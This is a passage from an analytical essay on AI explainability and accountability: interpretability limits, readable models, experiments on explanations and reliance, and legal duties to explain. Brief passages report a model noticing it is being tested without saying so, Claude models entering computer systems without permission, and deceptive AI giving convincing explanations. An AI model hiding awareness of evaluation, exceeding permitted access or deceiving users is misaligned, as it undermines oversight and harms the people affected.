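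Critics put the figure far lower. In October, *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an MIT Technology Review article in which Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01 per cent. This is compatible with the laboratories' figures, because someone can predict much of what a car will do while understanding little of its engine, and a researcher can explain one answer correctly while nearly all the rest of the model remains obscure.

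Hilton was responding to a 26,000-word essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who argues that models are more orderly than they look and that researchers have misread them. In an early image model, a single neuron responded to both cars and cats, which people had taken as a sign that the model was hopelessly tangled. Cammarata says the neuron detects a V shape found in both. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. One neuron in an old image model is not much evidence about a modern language model, but it is a useful warning that a mechanism may look senseless only because nobody has found the right description.

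The Google DeepMind team narrowed its aims partly because, as Smith writes, it was disappointed by the progress of attempts, including its own, to reverse-engineer whole models. Most techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, long reasoning and agents. According to Wiblin, Neel Nanda, a founder of the field who works at Google DeepMind, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites a criticism by Sharkey and colleagues that few findings have concretely improved performance. Engineers at Anthropic might disagree after repairing the Russian training data, but that repair fixed a single fault and did not explain how the model works.

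The computation required is part of the problem. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that building a readable substitute for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and that doing so for leading models is intractable. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only one word, or part of a word, at a time, but an agent may write many thousands of words before doing something harmful.

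Even a careful explanation may be incomplete. In 2023 researchers published an account of how small neural networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. In 2024 others argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different mechanism, and in 2025 a third group argued that both accounts were incomplete. Experts disagreed for two years about networks trained on a single mathematical task, so developers should be modest about how well they can explain a general-purpose model.

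The survey therefore recommends that researchers state how much they examined. "We found no circuit for deception among the most influential tenth of the connections" is a useful report, but "the model has no circuit for deception" goes beyond the evidence. The difference matters for accountability because a company would prefer to publish the broader claim.

### Rudin's case for readable models

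Rudin's solution is to stop using opaque models for important decisions. If a second model explains the first and always agrees with it, she argues, the first is unnecessary. If they agree only 90 per cent of the time, for example, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

Two models can also produce the same results in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the results of COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors that correlate with race, such as criminal history. That would not make its results fair, but a defendant would need a different argument to challenge them.

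Rudin goes too far in saying that explanations of opaque models must be wrong, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. Leena's bank could truthfully tell her that she would have qualified with €6,000 less debt, without giving her the rest of the formula. Rudin also mentions a hospital program that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Even an explanation produced afterwards, Rudin says, would have exposed this. Explanations of opaque models can therefore reveal faults, although they cannot show that none remain.

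Her proposal depends on readable models being accurate enough. Her best-known evidence is a list of three rules that a computer derived from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Clerks also have many more chances to make a mistake with COMPAS. If they mistype one entry in a hundred, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

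This comparison shows less about complexity than people often suppose, because Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if it were not secret. The three rules therefore show that a simple model can match a secret one. Rudin bases her claim about complex models on studies in which standard machine learning and readable models predicted reoffending about equally well, and on her own work on New York's electricity grid. Different algorithms in that work were at most 1 per cent apart on the same data, and her team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data than by changing the algorithm.

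The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as debts and previous offences, which banks and courts mostly use. Rudin says she has never found an important decision that required a fully opaque model, but she has worked mainly on problems with this kind of data. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in recognising images, and thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

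A court that used the three rules would be completely clear and might still be unjust, because the list predicts the arrest of every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never committed an offence. But since anyone can read that rule, a defendant's lawyer could object to it on the first day instead of hiring an expert to discover it.

Rudin proposes that governments forbid opaque models for certain important decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. This avoids London's objection, because no hospital would have to give up accuracy. A weaker version would make companies report how well readable models perform on the same task. The weaker rule may be needed first, since companies won't find a readable alternative if they never look for one. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who supports the stronger rule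 and thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

General-purpose language models do not have this option. A credit model makes one prediction from a fixed list of facts, but a language model has to handle almost any text, and the meaning of each word depends on the words around it. Nobody can write a short set of rules for that. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes models that must base their predictions on concepts chosen in advance, such as "wing colour" for identifying birds. These models lose accuracy when the list omits something important, and some versions recover the accuracy by also using unlabelled information.

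Researchers have also trained language models in which most internal connections are zero, which makes the remaining circuits smaller and easier to follow. Barez and colleagues report that such a model would have to be much larger than an ordinary model to be as capable, which is currently impractical. But a bank cannot excuse using Claude to score loans by saying that Anthropic is unable to offer a readable version, because the bank could use a formula like Leena's.

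### From understanding to accountability

Even if interpretability succeeded completely, and a developer's engineers could truthfully explain everything their model did, a borrower might still be no better off. Somebody would first have to translate the engineers' findings, which takes more than simpler wording. As Leena's two attributions show, the translator has to choose what to compare her with, and an accurate comparison can still mislead her. Some of the model's concepts may also have no equivalent in ordinary language.

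The right explanation depends on the reader. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that explanations for doctors and loan officers require no knowledge of machine learning and fit the way these professionals already make decisions. This is sensible, but the paper also mentions a danger. In a study it cites, laypeople's trust depended on how faithful an explanation was to the model, whereas experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. A company could therefore satisfy a loan officer with an explanation that matched the officer's beliefs but had little to do with the model.

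Someone independent also has to check the account, which requires access to the model, enough expertise to use the tools, and freedom to report the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and versions of their tool for openly available models. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but not to confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude.

There must also be a person or institution that answers for the decision. Rudin points out that a prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistake in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Even if the company's engineers understood exactly how the mistake arose and could explain it, the prisoner would still need a judge with the power to release him.

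People can often hold an organization accountable for how it uses a model without being able to interpret the model. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used a BreezoMeter model that rated the air as good, while other models rated it as dangerously bad and people found ash on their cars. Rudin complains that outsiders will never know why the model failed. But people did not need to know why to hold BreezoMeter and Google responsible for publishing a dangerous mistake. The same is true when the fault is in a human choice, such as the Houston district's decision to dismiss teachers over scores it had never checked, or when outcomes for a whole group reveal discrimination.

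Looking inside a system is necessary when the same behaviour could be acceptable or wrong depending on its cause. A bank may have refused the woman because of her sex, as she suspects, or for a legitimate reason. A model may behave well in a safety test because it is safe or because it has recognised the test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic's descriptions showed a model registering that it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers could not confirm directly what the model believed, so they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the signs of suspicion became less common. The model often did not mention its suspicion, so a regulator who read only its answers would often have missed it.

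## Whether explanations improve decisions in practice

If explanations help doctors make better decisions, a hospital that cares only about its patients' health has a reason to require them. Otherwise, the case for explaining AI to the people who use it has to depend on reasons other than results, such as respect for patients or the legitimacy of those who decide.

In the hypothetical hospital that compared two programs for checking scans, the doctor kept more of the readable program's right answers and corrected more of its mistakes. Real explanations might have both effects, or they might just make people accept more advice, good and bad. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept five more of every hundred right answers and five more of every hundred wrong ones. If the decision is yes or no and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the share of correct decisions rises by (0.9 × 5)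 − (0.1 × 5) = 4 percentage points, although nobody has become better at noticing mistakes. If the AI is right only half the time, the share does not change. Higher average accuracy therefore does not prove that people used an explanation to check the advice.

### How people respond to an AI's accuracy

Two well-known experiments vary the AI's accuracy, or what people believe about it, without giving any explanations. They are evidence that people rely on AI badly, but not that explanations would help.

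Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people online to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's and could then switch. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but different groups were told that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate. According to Buijsman, the group told 95 per cent ended up agreeing with the model 81 per cent of the time, and the group told 60 per cent ended up agreeing 75 per cent of the time. Halfway through, people learned that the model had been right on 80 per cent of the cases so far, and the stated accuracy then mattered much less. Paying people for correct answers made no detectable difference.

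He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy, but better understanding did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more sensibly.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. Some had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or almost always, and they knew which. Recruiters without AI were right 72.3 per cent of the time. The 75 per cent AI raised this by 3.1 points and the 85 per cent AI by 2.1. Writers often cite the experiment because recruiters did worse with the more accurate of these two AIs, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference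 was of borderline significance on a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence.

The evidence about effort is firmer. Recruiters without AI averaged twenty seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the stronger AI spent no extra time. Recruiters with the stronger AI reached about 74 per cent accuracy, roughly ten points lower than if they had copied it every time. They followed it so often that they added little of their own, but still departed from it too often to benefit fully from its accuracy.

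### Experiments that add an explanation

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. For half of them, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
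|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Kept own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 72% | 69% |
| Kept own answer when it was wrong and the AI was right | 70% | 61% |

Buijsman cites the fall from 55.5 to 53.9 per cent as an example of people failing to benefit from a much more accurate system. The AI was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was right on exactly half of them. On these reviews it was slightly less accurate than the participants, who were right not to follow it blindly.

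The last two rows of the table show how well people could tell good advice from bad. People who saw only the advice could hardly do so, since they kept their own answers about equally often whether those answers were right or wrong. People who saw the highlighted words gave up more of their wrong answers and not many more of their right ones. Their scores rose while the other group's fell. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02), although the difference between the two groups' final scores was not. The experiment is modest evidence that an explanation can help people judge advice.

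Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that people and an AI together did better than either alone, but that adding explanations did not improve their results further. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The review experiments had around 90 to 100 people in each group, and each person judged 50 reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Bansal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the people and the best team, so people could have improved by deferring to it.

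These experiments may disagree partly because their tasks differed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed Bansal's review experiments together with an older study of fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Explanations reliably helped people spot fake reviews, but hardly helped them tell whether a review was positive, because the explanations for that task contained little that people did not already know. Most readers can see that "delicious" is praise, but few know which words are common in fake reviews. Even for fake reviews, other information may be more useful than an explanation. A second reanalysis of Lai and Tan's data, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), found that people were better at judging when to rely on the AI if they knew its accuracy than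 if they saw a heatmap of important words.

These experiments used explanations produced after the fact, so Rudin could object that they did not test a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested one. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some participants could see the model's formula and others could not, but for almost every apartment they all saw the same prediction.

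People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when it was reliable. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw either the two-fact or the eight-fact formula could have worked out why the price was too high, yet they corrected it less than people who saw only the prediction.

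The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. When they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better at correcting mistakes when they had estimated every price before seeing the model. These results show that displaying the formula may not help a busy person notice an error. They are not a reason to avoid readable models, because auditors and engineers can still study the formula at leisure.

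They also weaken a defence of explanations that Buijsman offers. He notes that in many disappointing experiments, people could not predict the AI's outputs any better after seeing explanations, and concludes that the methods had failed to make the AI understandable. On this view, the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of real understanding. But people who saw the two-fact formula did predict the model's outputs better, and their own estimates were still no better.

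Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars, so professionals might do better. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Clinicians working alone were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a map highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray it had used. The researchers also tested AI that they had deliberately biased, for example by making it favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. This AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the biased AI's maps highlighted irrelevant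 parts of the X-ray, which gave clinicians a clue that something was wrong.

The most encouraging results come from explanations that make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people reasonably decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. In their five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the AI's route was comparatively easy to check. Buijsman reports that in a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, explanations designed for the task also reduced overreliance and improved performance.

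Anyone can see when a route through a maze runs into a wall, but people can rarely check an explanation of a loan decision so directly. A borrower's debts may be a good or a bad reason for refusal, depending on facts that the explanation leaves out.

### What the newest evidence adds

People now get much of their AI advice from language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. The largest body of evidence on working with them is the analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, which would lift an average performer above roughly 70 per cent of those working without AI. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was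 better.

Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger gain over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the best evidence so far that explanations go with better results. The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found no significant effect of explanations. But they call the new finding exploratory. They compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. They report no similar link between explanations and doing better than both the person and the AI alone, so the whole effect could come from people deferring more to a good AI.

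AI agents carried out the review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In the review, people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than others did, so the many experiments that rely on such people may underestimate how much professionals would gain.

Experiments that measure responses to good and bad advice separately are less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language, giving people either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each type of data. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 points with combined recommendations and 3.8 with separate ones. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference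 that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a large experiment that found a similar pattern. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The paper also describes a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The trial tested a standing warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally did not improve people's judgement about when to rely on the AI, and some people became more confident after judging badly.

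People may respond differently to evidence they can check than to an argument they can only read. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, whereas people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. But it fits with the effect of cited sources and with the maze results.

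Spatola's 2024 experiment, which Buijsman describes, is the main exception among these results. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it after it started to make more mistakes. Explanations may have kept the others alert by giving them something to think about. However, the chatbot was accurate at first, and explanations from a system that is usually wrong, or dishonest, could do harm. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with news headlines that supported the title's claim and found that such systems can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

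Together, the recent studies suggest that explanations often improve average results slightly, mainly because people accept more good advice. Explanations have not reliably helped people catch mistakes, which is the purpose of human oversight. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) also conclude that explanations have rarely produced the expected benefits when people and AI decide together.

### The people decided about

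All these experiments concern people who use AI to make a decision. A borrower who has been refused, by contrast, needs an explanation to understand the refusal, contest it or get a different result next time. There is much less evidence on whether explanations help with any of these, and a lot of it comes from people who were asked to imagine a decision, not people who were affected by one.

The apartment experiments offer an indirect clue about understanding, because their participants were ordinary people. Seeing a formula with two facts helped them predict the model's output, but those who saw a formula with eight facts were worse at this than people in the other groups. Leena, whose bank used four facts, might therefore benefit from seeing its formula, but disclosing a long formula in full could leave applicants more confused than before.

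More is known about whether explanations make people feel fairly treated. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) gave people descriptions of automated decisions, such as those on loans and insurance, with explanations in several styles. The style affected how just the decisions seemed mainly when people could compare several styles, and a real applicant normally sees only one. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the results made the division seem fairer to some people and less fair to others, whereas letting the group change the division consistently made it seem fairer. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer.

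Feeling fairly treated has some value, but a bank could produce that feeling without correcting any mistakes. The feeling could even be harmful if a borrower with good grounds for an appeal reads a plausible explanation and gives up. A rise in perceived fairness is therefore poor evidence that a bank has met its duty.

The closest thing to evidence about successful challenges comes from credit reports. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with a researcher's help. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score. Of those who disputed an error, four in five got some change to their report. Just over one in ten of all participants had their score change, and about one in twenty had it change by more than 25 points.

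These are substantial results, but they show what people can do when they see their data, have expert help and can use an established procedure for disputes. Nobody explained how a scoring model worked, and there was no unaided comparison group. The results apply better to people like the Arkansas woman, whom a company had confused with someone else, than to a borrower who thinks the bank's rule is unfair.

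The Apple Card programme for refused applicants might have provided evidence about the third purpose, but the enrolment figure does not show how many participants later got a card or how many would have got one anyway. Buijsman offers no data on whether people's challenges make explainable systems more accurate over time.

### What follows for a duty to explain

On this evidence, someone who cares only about results has no good reason to require an explanation for every AI recommendation. It is easier to argue that developers should provide an explanation when it would let a person check the answer quickly, as a cited source or a route through a maze does, because this is likely to prevent some mistakes. A developer that advertises explanations as a safeguard should also test whether users catch more errors with them. In Jabbour's study, clinicians who were given explanations still made wrong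 diagnoses because they followed a biased AI, so hospitals should not assume that explanations will protect their patients.

Anyone who cares about results also has to compare explanations with other ways of improving decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that decisions become more accurate when people and AI judge independently and someone then combines their answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. Neither arrangement requires anyone to understand how the model works, but someone must know how accurate it is.

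The experiments tested whether explanations help users make better decisions in the few minutes they spend on each case. They did not test whether explanations help engineers find faults or regulators detect discrimination, so they do not affect the argument from care, which requires developers to study dangerous models. They also do not affect the arguments from legitimacy and from cognitive agency, since neither depends on explanations improving anyone's decisions.

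Vredenburgh's argument depends more on whether explanations help in practice, because the right she proposes has to serve self-advocacy better than the alternatives would. If explanations did little to help people plan or contest decisions, while free advocates or routine audits did a lot, the advocates and audits would be better by her own test. She could reply that advocates need explanations too. That may well be true, but it would better support a duty to explain decisions to advocates than a duty to explain them to everyone.

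A randomised trial at a large lender could settle much of this. The lender would give every refused applicant the reasons the law requires. One randomly chosen group would also get a faithful account of what counted against them and what would have changed the result. A second group would get that account and a free adviser, and a third would get the adviser without the account. Independent reviewers who did not know which group an applicant was in would decide the appeals. The researchers would count how many mistaken refusals each group overturned, how many applicants later got a loan and whether they repaid it. They would also ask applicants how fairly they felt the lender had treated them, and test whether the answers were related to the outcome.

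The trial would have to be large, because most refusals are probably correct and few people appeal. If 100 of 20,000 applicants overturned a mistaken refusal without the fuller explanation and 150 of 20,000 did so with it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the same rates would produce 10 successes and 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

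The lender could study its loan officers at the same time. Some would see the model's explanations and others only its recommendations. The researchers would add test files on which they knew the model was wrong. The officers would need to work this way for months and learn how their decisions turned out, since people may learn which explanations deserve attention. Such feedback is uncommon in existing research, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies only ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task.

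## Whether the duty falls on developers, deployers or governments

A lender could run such a trial only if it had faithful explanations to give, and a lender that bought its model may not have them. Yet most arguments for explaining decisions place the duty on the lender. Vredenburgh's right to explanation, for instance, is a right against whoever makes the decision. The lender chose the model, set the cut-off score and refused the loan, while the developer may never have heard of the applicant. There are three plausible reasons to think the developer owes something too: the deployer may be unable to explain a decision without the developer's help, the developer may be the only party with access to the model, and some developers affect people directly.

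### How a duty reaches the developer

The developer of a lending model has a duty to give banks the information they need to explain their decisions, because it sells the model for judging borrowers and knows that banks owe borrowers reasons. If it withholds that information, it makes money from decisions it has left the banks unable to explain. The banks' need alone would not create this duty, just as someone who promises a friend a lift but has no car does not oblige a neighbour to lend one.

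American law treats drug makers similarly. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who then advise them. By the same reasoning, the developer owes the bank enough information to explain a refusal, and the bank owes the borrower the explanation, so the developer need not deal with borrowers.

This reasoning works only if the developer intends its product for such decisions or can see that deployers use it for them. A developer that clearly tells buyers not to use its model for lending is much less responsible if a bank ignores the warning. The bank cannot excuse itself by blaming the developer, since it could have bought a different model or none.

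Cheon assigned the duty first to developers because only they can directly make an algorithm explicable. Someone who is the only person able to help can have a duty to do so, like the only swimmer on a beach where a child is drowning, but usually only when the stakes are high and helping requires little sacrifice. AI developers have a further reason to help because they have often put themselves in this position. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret has chosen to be the only party that can study them, and it would be odd if that choice reduced its duties.

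The argument from access is weaker when a developer publishes the model's parameters, because a bank or a university can then examine the model too. But the developer may still be the only one that knows what data it used and which faults it found during development. A developer with exclusive access need not do all the explaining itself, since it could let qualified outsiders examine the model.

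People often use ChatGPT or Claude directly, with no bank or hospital in between. The developer is then also the deployer, and owes its users whatever a deployer owes. Similarly, in 1999 New Jersey's highest court held that drug manufacturers who advertise directly to patients can have their own duty to warn those patients. General-purpose models can also harm people who never use them, such as the owners of the computer systems that Claude models entered without permission in 2026. These people have no deployer to ask, so if anyone owes them anything, the developer does. But they need information about dangers and safeguards, and an account of individual outputs would do little for them.

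If a bank uses Claude to score loans, the bank owes the borrower an explanation because it turned a general model into a credit model. Anthropic did not design Claude for lending and affects the borrower only through the bank, so it owes the bank an honest account of what Claude cannot reliably do. The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility similarly. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of the system's provider, the Act's term for the developer.

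### Who must explain under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places duties over automated decisions on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 lets controllers make significant decisions by machine alone only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has consented. In those two cases, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

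The controller is usually the deployer, but in credit scoring an agency calculates the score and a lender acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without this rule, the applicant would get an explanation from neither company, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender would not have the information to explain it.

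In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union then settled what such an agency has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency, not the operator, to explain. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

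An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have given the same value. He also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

The Court of Justice instead held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. The judges added that the Viennese court might find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, like telling Leena that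 she needed €6,000 less debt.

The words "actually applied" matter most, because they exclude merely plausible explanations. They also mean that a company that does not understand its own model cannot use complexity as an excuse. It has to find a faithful way to describe the model or stop using it for such decisions. A counterfactual explanation may satisfy the court and still leave CK unable to judge whether the agency's criteria were reasonable. The judgment therefore gives her less than Vredenburgh would, because Vredenburgh thinks people also need the reasons for a rule.

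Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation because it had used her data to score her. If it had only written the software, and the phone operator had run it on its own computers, the operator would ordinarily have been the controller. The GDPR's duty to explain therefore applies to developers only when they also handle the data of the people being assessed. It doesn't cover lenders whose officials make real decisions with a model's help, or the tools that assist judges.

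The AI Act addresses both gaps. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any capacity it has to help explain its output. Article 86 establishes a right to an explanation from the deployer, which covers such assisted decisions. Together the two articles put the argument from dependence into law, since the developer must give the bank the information it needs to interpret the system's output, and the bank must explain its decision to the borrower.

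Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to regulators who ask for it, information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products, and a summary of the training data to the public. Most developers who release their models under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two requirements.

Not all of this applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it delayed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, so Article 53 remains in place. Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but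 providers of models that were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. If the bank is wrong, it must already give its customers explanations, even though its supplier does not have to provide the means to do so until December 2027. A legislature that divides a duty between two parties should make both parts take effect on the same day.

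### Who must disclose under American law

Three American states have passed laws for the largest developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

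New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (2026), reports that it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

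| Law | Who discloses | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller of the data | How it used a person's data to reach the result | The person | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Accuracy, limits, how to interpret outputs | Deployer | December 2027 for credit and similar uses |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Disputable before December 2027 |
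| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation; abilities and limits; summary of training data | Regulators; companies building on the model; the public | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Safety framework and model reports; incidents | The public; a state office | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Safety framework; incidents | The public; the state | January 2027 |
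| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Evidence for an annual audit | An independent auditor | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The state laws apply whether or not a deployer is involved, so they rest on the argument that developers affect the public directly. They would not help Leena, because they concern catastrophes and contain no equivalent of Article 13. An American lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, but without such a provision it has to obtain those reasons from its supplier by contract.

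### Publication, inspection and audit

These laws show that a developer can disclose different things to different people. It might publish information, open its records to a regulator, or let an independent auditor examine them and report the findings. Which of these the duty requires depends on what the information is for and what harm its misuse could cause.

Publication lets anyone check a claim, including people whom neither the company nor the government would have chosen. But companies left to themselves publish rather little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness, covering how they built their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing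 power, and the use and effects of their models.

Part of that fall is probably due to how the index was compiled. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators, added companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The index also appeared just before California's law took effect, so it doesn't measure what that law has achieved.

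IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that the companies with the most advanced models could do the same, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has fewer secrets that those leading companies would want. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published their models' parameters but averaged only 30, so publishing parameters did not guarantee openness about anything else.

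The index is also relevant to the view that developers owe evidence of reliability instead of explanations. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A high score is weak evidence of reliability if the model was trained on the questions, so even people who want only such evidence were not getting it.

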